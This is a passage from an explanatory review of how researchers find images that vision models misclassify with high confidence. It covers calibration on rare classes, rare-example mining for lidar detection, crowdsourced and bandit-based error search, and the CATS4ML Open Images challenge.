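The first score is high when the photograph is unlikely for every class. The researchers estimated it by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features, taken from the network's last layer before the class scores. The second score depends only on the class's share of the training set. A class with 1 per cent of the photographs scores 4.6, and one with 0.01 per cent scores 9.2.

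They sorted ImageNet photographs by the first score. For the second score, they used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have many training photographs and others have very few. The table divides each test set into fifths.

| Fifth | ImageNet, sorted by photograph: calibration error | ImageNet-LT, sorted by class: calibration error | ImageNet-LT, sorted by class: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
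| Most usual | 0.029 | 0.019 | 71.6% |
| Second | 0.039 | 0.032 | 59.2% |
| Third | 0.050 | 0.081 | 48.1% |
| Fourth | 0.062 | 0.171 | 30.9% |
| Least usual | 0.084 | 0.324 | 11.3% |

Calibration gets worse down both columns, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. The columns come from different networks trained on different data, so comparing them does not show that a rare class is a worse problem than an odd photograph.

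Overconfidence also differs from confident error. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error, so mean confidence in the rarest fifth of classes was at most the accuracy of 0.113 plus the calibration error of 0.324, or about 0.44. At most half of those photographs can therefore have had a confidence of 0.90 or above, and the true share may be far lower. A model that is right 11 per cent of the time with a mean confidence of 0.44 is badly overconfident, but many of its errors would still go to a human checker.

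Image models were less accurate on unusual photographs than on typical ones they classified with similar confidence. So if a model labels two photographs "doughnut" with 0.95 confidence, and one looks unlike anything in the training set, that one's label is less likely to be correct.

This also explains why using one temperature for all photographs works poorly. On ImageNet-LT, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error of the rarest fifth from 0.324 to 0.230 but raised that of the most common fifth from 0.019 to 0.073. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead adjusted the temperature according to how unusual the photograph is and added a correction for each class. The calibration error of the rarest fifth fell to 0.082 and its accuracy rose from 11.3 to 31.8 per cent, but accuracy on the most common fifth fell from 71.6 to 62.7 per cent.

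The two scores only roughly match the two sides of the rare-and-tricky grid. A photograph of a rainbow bagel and an edge-on photograph of an ordinary bagel can both be unusual, but only the second is a tricky view. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also report the two scores on different data sets, so their results cannot show what happens when an unusual photograph also belongs to an unusual class.

### Which difficult examples are worth labelling

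Developers who can pay for only a few new labels need to know which difficult examples will improve the model. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) studied this for self-driving cars at Waymo. Their detector finds vehicles using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so the evidence does not come from photographs.

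Jiang and colleagues call an object rare if the training set contains few like it, and hard if the sensor data is too poor to identify it, for instance because the object is far away or mostly hidden. More labels should fix the problem for rare objects but not for hard ones. Detectors may disagree about an object for either reason, so the team trained five detectors, looked for objects that they scored differently, and discarded those more than 50 metres away or with too few laser points.

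A second method estimates rarity directly by fitting a probability model to the detector's features and selecting the objects with the lowest probability. To compare methods, the researchers used each one to choose 1,268 objects for labelling and counted how many were vehicles longer than 7 metres, which they knew to be uncommon.

| How they chose objects | Share that were large vehicles |
|---|---|
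| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement between detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, without hard objects | 24.6% |
| Low probability | 30.6% |
| Low probability, without hard objects | 31.9% |

They then retrained the detector with the new labels. Choosing objects that the detector had got wrong or was unsure about did not help, because this favoured hard ones. Choosing rare objects, and labelling everything else automatically, raised the detection score for large vehicles from 43.6 to 57.1, close to the 60.2 of a detector trained entirely on human labels. The rarest objects remain a serious problem. Even with full human labelling, the score for pedestrians was 0.757 overall but only 0.111 on the rarest 5 per cent. Some of that gap may come from faulty labels, since the researchers found several faulty labels among the rarest vehicles.

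People can recognize what a tricky photograph shows, so better training could in principle correct the model's error. This distinguishes tricky photographs from hard ones, such as a photograph of a distant bus that covers only a few pixels. Many tricky cases, such as an overturned bus in clear daylight, would count as rare under Jiang and colleagues' definition, because the model lacks examples of that view.

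The filter for hard objects also discards objects that are both rare and hard. Discarding them makes sense when labels are expensive, but the experiment then can't show whether labelling a rare object in clear views helps the detector recognise it in poor ones. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that such labelling helps less than hoped unless the labels cover a range of views.

### What a direct test would need

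None of these five papers tests ordinary photographs sorted by both how common the object is and how difficult the view is, with the model's confidence recorded for each. Zhou and colleagues come closest. They vary class size and view together, but they use handwritten characters and report changes in confidence rather than confident errors.

Researchers could build much of this test from existing material. They could train a classifier on ImageNet-LT, where the number of training photographs per class is known, and test it on the photographs annotated for ImageNet-X. They would then count errors above a fixed confidence threshold for each combination of class size and view.

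Some groups would be too small to show a gap reliably. With 100 photographs in each cell of the invented table, the 20-point gap between 40 and 60 per cent would have a standard error of about 8 points, so it would probably show up. Detecting a 5-point gap would take roughly 1,600 photographs per cell. For each fifth of the classes, *ImageNet-X* has about 3,000 photographs in which pose is the main difference, but only about 57 in which texture is.

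## Ways of finding errors that the model does not flag

Confident errors are hard to find because there are few of them among many correct answers with the same confidence, and checking each answer takes time. Researchers have therefore searched using information other than confidence, such as errors they have already found, existing labels, and people's guesses about what will fool the model.

### What random checking costs

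Suppose 1 in 200 of a classifier's confident answers is wrong. Someone who checks confident answers at random will need about 10,000 checks to find 50 errors. At 20 seconds a check, that is about 56 hours of work, or 167 if three people check each photograph. If a tenth of the errors involve shiny bagels, the 50 will include only about five of them, which may be too few for anyone to notice the pattern.

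Checking takes much more work when the thing that the model misses is rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives an example from web pages, of which less than 0.1 per cent contain hate speech. If a filter is wrong about 5 per cent of hateful pages and 5 per cent of harmless ones, a checker must read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the filter let through. Those pages will include about 1,000 harmless ones that the filter wrongly blocked.

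Checking the least confident answers first finds more errors per hour, but they are known unknowns.

### Paying people to fool the model

Attenberg and colleagues turned the search into a paid game. They had two classifiers that screened web pages for advertisers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, and they asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to find pages that the classifiers got wrong. In the final design, a round went as follows:

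1. The worker enters the address of a page, and the system immediately shows the classifier's label.
2. If the worker thinks that the label is wrong, they submit the page and receive provisional points.
3. A trusted person labels the page. If the classifier was wrong, the points become money.

Workers earned 1 cent for every five addresses, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each error. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence, so they earned the full 50 cents for an error made with nearly 100 per cent confidence and less for one made with 75 per cent. They also earned a small bonus for pages that the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence.

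In earlier designs, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hateful, because those were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some entered random addresses and insisted that every label was wrong. The researchers dealt with both problems by splitting the game in two, so that each worker looked for one specified kind of error.

They compared the game with a random sample that took equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence.

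| Classifier | Errors among pages from the game | Errors among sampled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | over 25% | 16% |

The sample contained more low-confidence answers than a plain random sample would, so it was a demanding comparison. Most of its errors were near misses. A quarter of the errors from the game were pages that the classifier had passed as harmless with 100 per cent confidence. If that share holds for hate speech, about 7 in every 100 submitted pages were errors of this kind.

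These percentages reflect the judges' time better than the workers', because workers saw the classifier's label before submitting a page. A worker could try twenty pages and submit only the one the classifier got wrong.

Attenberg and colleagues also trained new classifiers on errors from the game, and these classifiers predicted other errors from it well. They conclude that the errors form coherent groups. That is probably right, but workers who find a trick that earns them money will repeat it, so some of the coherence may come from the workers' habits.

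It is harder for people to supply inputs that fool a model when those inputs are photographs. In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), Han, Dong and Demartini argue that asking people to produce such images is unrealistic, and that even searching the web for them is difficult and hard to scale up. The CATS4ML contest avoided part of the problem by giving people an existing collection to search.

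### Letting early finds direct the search

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses an algorithm to choose the photographs, so people only have to label them. The algorithm needs a pool of unlabelled photographs, the model's answers and a limit on how many photographs people will check, but no access to the model's workings or training data. It searches one class at a time and considers only answers with a confidence above a threshold, set at 0.65 in the paper.

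The algorithm first sorts these photographs into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and attaches a short description to each group. It then treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts, a set-up known as a multi-armed bandit. After checking one photograph from every group, it always draws the next from the group with the highest value of:

average reward + √(2 × ln(total checks) / checks in this group)

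The second term is large for groups with few checks, so the algorithm does not stop checking a group after one or two correct answers. In the image test, an error scored 0.8 and a correct answer scored −0.2, because each check subtracted 0.2 from the score.

Suppose that there are two groups. Ten checks in group A have found four errors, and two checks in group B have found none. A scores 0.20 + 0.70 = 0.90, and B scores −0.20 + 1.58 = 1.38, so the next check goes to B. If B still has no errors after five checks, its score falls to 0.84 while A's rises to 0.94, and the search returns to A. (The full method also gives less weight to old results from a group as its photographs run out.)

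Lakkaraju and colleagues tested an algorithm that chooses which photographs to check, using 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained a classifier only on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so it learned to call pale dogs "cat". The algorithm checked many photographs from a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs, but few of white cats, which the classifier mostly labelled correctly. When it could check one fifth of the available photographs, it came closer to the best possible reward than checking at random or choosing the photographs least like the training set.

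The test favoured the method because the researchers had created one large, well-defined fault, and every pale dog in the pool was an error the method could find. When errors are scarce, the algorithm can easily miss a group that contains them. If 5 per cent of the photographs in a group are errors, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 checks will find none.

Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that confident errors cluster together and that the available features can tell the clusters apart. The choice of features matters a great deal for tricky cases. If photographs are clustered by the classifier's own features, a bagel that it confidently labels "doughnut" will probably land among the real doughnuts, because the features that misled the classifier also determine the photograph's cluster. Separating the bagel from the doughnuts requires a feature that the classifier ignored, such as the presence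 of cream cheese.

### Rewarding variety

Once the bandit algorithm finds a group with many errors, its reward favors staying there. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that a fifth nearly identical error earns as much as the first error of a new kind. They repeated the experiment with a classifier trained without any photographs of black cats. The first five errors found by the best possible bandit strategy were mostly photographs of striped tabby cats near a cage.

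Their alternative rewards a set of errors for how much of the pool it resembles:

reward = Σ over photographs x of (confidence in x × similarity between x and the closest error found)

An example pool contains two photographs of tabbies in cages and two of black cats on sofas, all labelled with 0.9 confidence. Each photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.9 to the other in its pair and 0.1 to those in the other pair. If all four labels are wrong, finding the first tabby scores 1.89. After that, finding the second tabby would add only 0.09, while finding a black cat would add 1.53. The bandit's reward would be the same for either.

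Bansal and Weld's algorithm estimates the chance that the model has misclassified a photograph from the results so far for that photograph's group. It multiplies that chance by the reward that the photograph would add, and checks the photograph with the highest product. On the cats and dogs, its total reward was on average 46 per cent higher than the bandit's, but only 48 per cent of that of a similar algorithm that was given all the errors in advance. On three sets of text, its reward was between 24 and 43 per cent higher than the bandit's.

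These gains are measured by the reward that Bansal and Weld defined, which the bandit was not designed to maximise, so they do not show that the new method finds more errors. The bandit even did worse than simply checking the least confident answers in the pool. The reward itself is flawed because its sum includes correctly labelled photographs, so an error in a crowded region scores well even if nearly all its neighbours are labelled correctly. Bansal and Weld also measured the similarity of photographs from raw pixels, which is crude because two photographs of the same cat may count as dissimilar if the cat is on the left in one and on the right in the other.

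The bandit tends to keep searching where it has already found errors. This helps a developer who already knows about a fault and needs 500 examples to retrain the model, but a developer who wants a list of the model's faults needs a more varied set of errors.

### Combining people and algorithms

In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) show workers a simple rule that approximates the model's behaviour and challenge them to find or write counterexamples. For film reviews, the rule might be that a review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. A worker sees a review that meets the rule's condition. If the review is already negative, the worker reports it as an error. Otherwise the worker rewrites it to be negative while still meeting the condition, for instance by adding that the best part of the film was the end.

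On three text datasets, using an algorithm to choose between rules earned 32 to 69 per cent more than the bandit method, after subtracting the cost of the work. The rules seem to have helped more than the algorithm, because choosing rules at random did about as well.

People can apply the same idea to photographs without editing them. If the rule is "a glossy ring is a doughnut", a person can photograph a glossy bagel. Editing an existing picture would be quicker, but the result would no longer be an unaltered photograph. Vandenhof and Law tested only text, so it is unknown how well people could do this with photographs.

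Han and colleagues look for photographs that people and the model see differently. They trained a classifier on about 1,000 photographs of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on photographs that also showed aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks, for which it had no label. It called one aeroplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999. Their method has four steps:

1. Five people describe each photograph, and a program extracts the nouns from their descriptions.
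2. For each confident answer, the program lists the 100 photographs most similar to it according to the classifier's features, and the 100 most similar according to the nouns.
3. It selects the 100 photographs for which the two lists agree least, since these are the likeliest errors.
4. The researchers add those photographs to the training set with labels taken from the descriptions, retrain the classifier and start again.

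At first the classifier got all 529 photographs of the missing classes wrong, in a test set of 1,037. By the tenth round it got 134 photographs of those classes wrong, in a test set of 967, and its overall accuracy had risen from 46 to 82 per cent. It was also less confident in its remaining errors on those classes, at about the same level as in its errors on familiar classes. Retraining had therefore turned some confident errors into known unknowns, which is useful even when the label stays wrong.

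Han and colleagues' method found more confident errors than the bandit or coverage methods did for the same number of selected photographs. But for up to 500 photographs, those chosen by the coverage method improved the retrained classifier more, because they were spread more evenly over the missing classes.

The comparison leaves out most of the human work. The method needs 5,000 descriptions, five for each of 1,000 photographs, to select 100 photographs, while the bandit needs one label for each photograph it selects. Anyone who describes a picture of a giraffe will probably write "giraffe", so a program could just compare that word with the classifier's label. The method makes most sense when descriptions already exist, as they did for Han and colleagues.

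### Mining a pool that already has labels

When people have already labelled a large collection of photographs for another purpose, a computer can easily compare those labels with a model's confident answers, so people need to check only the disagreements. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) did this for object detectors, which draw a box around each object as well as naming it.

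The researchers ran a detector called EfficientDet-D7 on the Open Images training set, about 1.9 million photographs with boxes for 600 kinds of object. The detector had been trained on COCO, which labels 80 kinds. The researchers kept a photograph if the detector made at least one apparent mistake with a confidence above 0.8. The mistake could be a box with the wrong name or a box that matched no labelled object. Two boxes matched if the area they shared was more than half of the total area they covered.

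This gave 43,860 candidate photographs. Open Images does not have a box for every object, so a correct detection can look like a mistake. Five people therefore checked each candidate's label. They also removed objects that were blurred, partly hidden, badly boxed or only pictures of the real thing. That left 7,934 photographs, or 18 per cent.

The saving is large. The final set amounts to about 1 in 240 of the original photographs, while people had to examine only five or six candidates for each one they kept. (One in 240 is not the detector's error rate, because the filter discarded real errors on blurred or hidden objects.)

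Lau and colleagues score detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds the objects, places the boxes well and avoids false detections.

| Detector | COCO | Natural Adversarial Objects | Same, ignoring confusions with unlisted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
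| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

EfficientDet-D7's score fell by 39.8 points, or 74.5 per cent of its COCO score. About a third of the fall came from objects outside the detector's 80 classes, such as a shark labelled "airplane" or a coin labelled "clock". When the researchers stopped counting these as mistakes, the fall was 50 per cent, and Faster R-CNN's score did not fall.

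Selection explains some of the fall, since the photographs were chosen because EfficientDet-D7 failed on them. But RetinaNet was not used in the selection, and its score still fell by 72 per cent. Detectors can also do badly on photographs that were not selected by model error. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* reports that an EfficientDet model scored 51.2 on COCO and 23.9 on ObjectNet photographs, a fall of 53 per cent. However, that set has only one labelled object per picture, so some detections counted as false may be correct.

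The collection also helped to explain the errors. Kim (2022), in *How to Identify a Model's Vulnerabilities to Natural Adversarial Objects*, notes that COCO has no class for fish and so contains few underwater photographs, and that the collection has many pictures of the kinds that COCO lacks. The team pasted objects onto six other backgrounds, including a beach, a road and the sky, and the detector's confidence in its label hardly changed. They also cut up a shark that the detector had labelled "airplane" and shuffled the pieces, and the label stayed the same.

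These detectors made too little use of an object's surroundings. A detector that used the water as context might have ruled out an aeroplane. Li and colleagues found the opposite problem in classifiers on ImageNet-A, where surroundings often led to errors. The difference makes sense because detectors learn from boxes that mark the object, while classifiers learn from whole photographs.

### Comparing what the model uses with what it should use

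A list of errors is more useful if it explains what the errors have in common. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *What Should You Know?*, illustrate this with a photograph of a kitchen that a classifier labelled "conference room". A map of the pixels that most affected the answer highlighted a chair and the ceiling. People said that the microwave, oven, counter and sink made the room a kitchen. The map alone would suggest that chairs misled the classifier, but comparing it with people's answers also shows that the classifier ignored the oven.

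Their system, Scalpel-HS, makes this comparison on a few representative photographs and extends the results to the rest:

1. A program lists the objects in each photograph and the relations between them. It groups similar photographs and picks one from each group.
2. Workers correct the list for each chosen photograph and mark the smallest set of objects that identifies the scene.
3. Other workers name the objects that the pixel map highlights.
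4. The system combines the answers into a short description, such as "kitchen, oven missed, labelled conference room". It then flags confident answers in the same group as likely errors of the same kind.

The researchers needed some errors whose true causes they knew, so they created them. To make a classifier depend on beds, for example, they removed photographs containing beds from every training class except "bedroom". They then measured each method's precision and recall in finding confident errors. The table gives the results for one classifier on a set of indoor photographs called Places.

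| Method | Relying on a misleading object: precision | Recall | Missing a relevant object: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38% | 19% | 21% | 8% |
| Least confident first | 35% | 17% | 59% | 22% |
| Bandit | 63% | 38% | 55% | 63% |
| Scalpel-HS | 86% | 52% | 71% | 53% |

Checking the least confident answers first was no better than random checking for errors caused by a misleading object, but it found nearly three times as many errors as random checking in the other half of the table. These results don't support a conclusion as strong as that of Sharifi Noorian and colleagues, who say that methods for finding known unknowns do not work for confident errors.

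Scalpel-HS scored higher than the bandit on combined precision and recall in every test, by an average of 31 per cent. The gain was small for missed objects on Places, where the bandit had higher recall. Asking people what the model should have learned, as well as what it used, added about 5 percentage points to precision and recall.

Scalpel-HS also explained errors that the researchers had not created, such as hospital rooms that the classifier labeled as bathrooms because of a sink and counter. These explanations rely on pixel maps, so errors in the maps can make them wrong.

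*Perspective*, a later system from the same group (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), looks for photographs that people find untypical of their class, and does not need a classifier's errors to do so. The annotator sees each photograph beside others of the same class and beside similar pictures from any class, rates how typical it is, and picks reasons from a list of 20. A program selects the photographs to rate by discarding those that simple classifiers easily get right and ranking the rest by how unusual their features are. In a test, 29 per cent of the program's top 1,000 choices were untypical.

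The team and their crowd workers rated 10,000 photographs from Open Images and found 1,925 untypical ones. They gave reasons for a sample of 220, often several for one photograph:

- 60 per cent showed the object in an unusual context, such as a muffin in a glass.
- 36 per cent used an unusual medium for the class, such as a photograph of a doll.
- 29 per cent showed an object with an unusual shape or other attribute.
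- 21 per cent had most of the object hidden.
- 15 per cent had an unusual viewpoint.

Poor lighting was rare, as it was in *ImageNet-X*.

Models did worse on the untypical photographs. A DenseNet that Sharifi Noorian and colleagues had trained further on these classes labelled 64 per cent of typical photographs correctly and 43 per cent of untypical ones. Three commercial services averaged 27 per cent on typical photographs and 18 per cent on untypical ones, even when any of five guesses could count. The gap makes untypical photographs a good place to look for errors, but models label many of them correctly, and the study does not report how confident the wrong answers were. The team also found that a typical photograph can mislead a model. One model labelled a bird on a beach "firefighter", probably because there was a red boat behind it.

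### Finding failing groups automatically

If a pool of photographs has labels, a program can look for groups that the model often misclassifies, without further help from people. It clusters the photographs, counts the confident errors in each cluster and reports the worst clusters. An image-text model can then suggest a description for each cluster by finding words that match its pictures.

Searching many clusters produces false alarms. Suppose a program divides 20,000 confident answers into 1,000 clusters of 20, and every answer has the same 1 in 200 chance of being wrong, so there is no real pattern. About four or five clusters will still contain at least two errors, which is at least 20 times the average rate. A person shown the pictures in one of these clusters could probably think of a plausible explanation. The developer should therefore collect new photographs that fit that explanation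 and see whether the model fails on those too.

Developers can also use language to search for errors they suspect. A developer who suspects that the model confuses bagels with doughnuts when no seeds are visible can type "a plain glossy bagel" into an image-text model, retrieve the 100 closest photographs from an unlabelled pool and check them. If 30 are confident errors, the guess was good. Finding that many by checking photographs at random would have taken about 6,000 checks.

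The search model also makes mistakes. If it too takes a glossy bagel for a doughnut, it will rank that photograph low for "bagel", and the developer will miss the error. Searching for "doughnut" as well and checking the results for bagels would help.

### Which methods can reach rare cases

A method that searches a fixed pool cannot find errors on objects missing from the pool. If an object appears in 1 photograph in 100,000, a random pool of 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no photographs of it. A pool of 300,000 would contain about three, which is too few for a bandit algorithm to learn the error rate for that group.

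Scalpel-HS had trouble finding small groups of errors. One fault the researchers created, a tendency to label rooms with chairs "conference room", caused only 9 errors on Places and 13 on a second set of photographs. The system found one of the 9 and none of the 13. It also found just 5 per cent of a group of 207, so size was not the only difficulty.

An object that is rare in both the training data and the pool being searched is much harder to find than one that is rare only in training. The cat and dog experiments don't test this problem, because the researchers removed a common kind of animal from training but left plenty of them in the pool. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the missing classes made up about half the pool.

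*Natural Adversarial Objects* comes closer to a solution because it drew on a much broader pool of images than the detector's training set. That pool, Open Images, has labels for 600 kinds of object, including sharks, coins and moths, which are not among the detector's 80 classes. However, somebody had to label those objects first, and the method could still miss an object outside the 600 kinds.

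The game in *Beat the Machine* does not limit players to a fixed pool of images, so they can in principle use anything on the web. But they search only for things that occur to them, and they may never have heard of a night snake and could not check the label if they had. To find errors on rare species, breeds or tools, the players would need to be specialists, or the developer would need to take a list of names from a field guide or catalogue and search for each one.

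Searching a large pool of photographs works better for tricky cases of common objects than for rare cases. A pool of a million everyday photographs probably contains many bagels, and some of them will look like doughnuts. The search can still miss these if it groups photographs by the same features that fooled the model, so a developer gains more from using different features or human descriptions than from enlarging the pool.

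## The CATS4ML challenge: what people found in Open Images

In the CATS4ML challenge, Google gave people a large pool of pictures and let them decide where to look for errors. The contest ran from January to April 2021, and ten people submitted entries. *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google researchers then ran six models on the submissions and paid raters to check them. The raters also gave reasons for the models' errors. These reasons are a natural test of the division into rare and tricky cases, because that division comes from a news report on this contest.

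### The rules

The pool contained 1.3 million pictures from Open Images, a public collection of about 9 million. Models had labelled the collection from a list of about 20,000 labels, and people had checked only some of the results. Contestants looked for errors on 24 target labels, according to the slides in *CATS4ML*. Parrish and colleagues list 23 and do not explain the difference:

- **Objects:** bird, canoe, lipstick, chopsticks, muffin, pizza, croissant, American football
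- **Roles and professions:** athlete, physician, nurse, teacher, chef, firefighter, coach, construction worker, bus driver
- **Events:** funeral, Thanksgiving, graduation
- **Abstract concepts:** child, smile, selfie

The organisers used "bagel" and "doughnut" to explain the contest, though neither is among the 23 labels. They avoided controversial labels but deliberately included vague ones, such as "child" and "physician".

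Contestants could download the pictures or browse them in a web viewer. The slides suggest searching for "muffin" and looking through the results for anything that isn't a muffin. Contestants then submitted a list of image-label pairs and could submit more whenever they found them. Android Police reported that there were no prizes, but a public leaderboard ranked the entrants.

Human raters voted on whether each label applied, and the organisers compared the vote with the average score of several models. The contestant earned points if the two disagreed. A picture that the models wrongly labelled "muffin" therefore earned points, but a real muffin that they labelled correctly did not, however odd it looked.

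Aroyo and Paritosh wanted examples that models get confidently wrong, but an average score is a weak test of confidence. Suppose an average above 0.5 counted as a yes (they announced no cut-off), and six models scored a photo of a bread roll 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 for "muffin". The average is 0.6, so this would count as an error, although only one model was confident.

### Checking the submissions

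Eight of the contestants came from universities and two from industry. Four were in the United States, two each in Australia and India, and one each in Japan and the Netherlands, according to an earlier version of the study, *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023). They submitted more than 14,000 pairs. Removing invalid pairs and duplicates left 10,668. (Paritosh (2021), in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, counts 13,000 submissions and names version 6 of Open Images, where the later study names version 4.)

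The researchers checked the pairs in three stages:

1. They asked 41 raters in the United States, India and Canada whether the label applied to the picture. Each pair received 19 answers of "yes", "no" or "unable to tell". The raters had no special training and took 5.6 seconds per pair on average.
2. Two members of the research team studied 2,035 pairs and drew up a list of seven reasons for model errors.
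3. They showed 8,326 of the pairs to 56 new raters in the United States and India. These were pairs on which at least one model disagreed with the majority of the first raters, or on which those raters disagreed among themselves. The new raters saw a model's answer and judged whether it was right. If they thought it was wrong, they chose a main reason and could add another. Each pair received 14 answers.

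The researchers then combined the answers from both groups of raters. They called a pair a clear yes if at least 66 per cent of the answers meant the label applied, a clear no if at least 66 per cent meant it did not, and ambiguous otherwise.

### Which submissions people could agree on

Of the 10,668 pairs, 4,300 (40.3 per cent) were a clear yes, 2,264 (21.2 per cent) a clear no and 4,104 (38.5 per cent) ambiguous. The ambiguous pairs failed the contest's requirement that people can interpret the picture reliably. The requirement was fairly lenient, because a pair with 33 answers counted as clear even if 11 disagreed with the rest.

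The proportions varied greatly between labels.

| Label | Pairs | Clear yes | Clear no | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 2,781 | 1,305 | 43 | 1,433 |
| Smile | 1,035 | 721 | 53 | 261 |
| Lipstick | 936 | 451 | 20 | 465 |
| Canoe | 933 | 63 | 488 | 382 |
| Chopsticks | 877 | 108 | 702 | 67 |
| Athlete | 767 | 630 | 14 | 123 |
| Muffin | 539 | 19 | 428 | 92 |
| Coach | 215 | 9 | 19 | 187 |
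| Graduation | 55 | 49 | 3 | 3 |

A model can make only false negatives on clear yes pairs and only false positives on clear no pairs, so these counts limit the kinds of error it could make. Nearly all the clear bird pairs are yes, so the errors on them must be mostly false negatives, while the errors on muffins must be mostly false positives. Canoes, chopsticks and muffins make up 71 per cent of the clear no pairs.

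### How many models each pair fooled

Parrish and colleagues compared the 6,564 clear pairs with the answers of six models. Google developed all six between 2015 and 2022 as variants of a classifier called InceptionV2.

| Models that were wrong | Clear pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,784 | 27.2% |
| 1 | 1,207 | 18.4% |
| 2 | 1,426 | 21.7% |
| 3 | 578 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 472 | 7.2% |
| 5 | 387 | 5.9% |
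| 6 | 710 | 10.8% |

At least one model was wrong on 72.8 per cent of the clear pairs. But the contest's rules required a disagreement with the average of several models, so errors by one or two models would often not have scored. At least four models were wrong on 1,569 pairs, which is 24 per cent of the clear pairs and 15 per cent of everything the contestants found. (The 2024 paper prints 2.7 per cent for the 472 pairs that exactly four models got wrong, but the correct figure is 7.2 per cent, as Parrish and colleagues gave it in 2023.)

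The models shared far more errors than chance would produce. The counts imply that the models were wrong on an average of about 35 per cent of the clear pairs. If every pair were equally difficult and the models erred independently, all six would be wrong on about 0.2 per cent of the pairs (0.35⁶), or roughly a dozen. In fact, all six were wrong on 710.

Some pictures are presumably difficult for any classifier, which would explain part of this. But the six models also have similar designs and may share some training pictures, so an error common to all six could be a weakness of Google's InceptionV2 models. These results don't show whether a different kind of model would make the same error.

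The number of models fooled is also a poor measure of confidence. Six models that wrongly answer yes with a score of 0.55 add more to that number than one model that wrongly answers yes with 0.99. The contest was meant to find confident errors, but Parrish and colleagues report disagreements between models and people without the scores behind the wrong answers. Readers therefore can't tell from the published results how many of the 710 pairs are confident errors at any threshold.

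### The reasons that raters gave

The researchers counted a reason for a pair if at least a quarter of the 14 raters (four or more) named it. A pair could have several reasons. The table shows the most common reasons and the share of pairs each applied to. It covers only clear pairs that at least one model got wrong and that the second group of raters examined.

| Models wrong | Pairs | Visual similarity | Atypical depiction | Misleading background | Other |
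|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,137 | 4% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1,404 | 15% | 59% | 41% | 39% |
| 3 | 562 | 18% | 55% | 38% | 28% |
| 4 | 471 | 31% | 48% | 37% | 23% |
| 5 | 387 | 51% | 39% | 29% | 22% |
| 6 | 710 | 55% | 33% | 30% | 18% |
| All | 4,671 | 23% | 38% | 28% | 22% |

Visual similarity means the picture shows something that looks like what the label names, such as a bat that a model labels "bird". The four remaining reasons were an ambiguous label (117 pairs), an artistic depiction (59), poor image quality (45) and an object outside its typical context (12).

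In the counts reported by Parrish and colleagues, atypical depiction is the most frequent reason for model errors, with 1,768 pairs, followed by misleading background with 1,294 and visual similarity with 1,083. This contradicts their statement that visual similarity is the most frequent reason. Visual similarity does rank first among the pairs that five or six models got wrong, and among those that only one got wrong.

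Hardly any reasons counted for pairs that fooled only one model. The raters saw only one machine answer per pair, and because five of the six models were right, that answer was probably right too, so there was no error to explain. Atypical depiction counted as a reason for half of the remaining pairs.

Visual similarity is more common, and atypical depiction less common, among pictures that fool more models. One possible explanation is that a close lookalike has most of the features of a muffin, so it raises the "muffin" score in every model, while an odd-looking muffin may lack the features that one model relies on but keep those that another uses. Nobody tested this on the contest's pictures, and a simpler possible explanation is the choice of labels. Errors from lookalikes are mostly false alarms, and most of the clear "no" pairs concern canoes, chopsticks and muffins. The 55 per cent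 figure may therefore depend heavily on these three labels.

The reasons are also opinions. Raters can see that a bat looks like a bird, but when they say that a model relied too much on the background, they are guessing which part of the picture produced its score. The cropping experiments on ImageNet-A are better evidence of the background's effect, because they removed the background and measured what changed. Raters also chose "other" often enough for it to count on 1,035 pairs, so the seven reasons leave many errors unexplained.

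### Testing the three kinds against the reasons

The seven reasons do not include the object being absent from the model's training data. Misleading backgrounds, lookalikes and many atypical depictions all count as "tricky". If the reasons are taken at face value, the contest found many tricky cases and no rare ones.

But the study could hardly have identified rare cases, because that would have required knowing how many training pictures showed each object. Neither the raters nor the two team members who wrote the list worked from the training data; they compared pictures with model answers.

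The target labels were also mostly everyday words, such as "bird" and "pizza". The models had presumably trained on many pictures of both, so a missed bird is unlikely to come from a rare class, though it could still be an unusual variety. If a model missed an obscure species because few birds in its training data had that shape, raters would probably have chosen "atypical depiction", as they might for a sparrow photographed from behind. "Atypical depiction", the most common reason, may therefore include both rare and tricky cases.

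Some false alarms could also be rare cases. If a model labels a bat "bird", raters would attribute the error to visual similarity, but the model might have told the two apart if it had trained on more bats. The contest's question was only whether the picture shows a bird, so a "no" does not record what the animal is. Researchers would have to identify the real object in each clear no pair and count how many training pictures show it to find out whether the case is rare as well as tricky.

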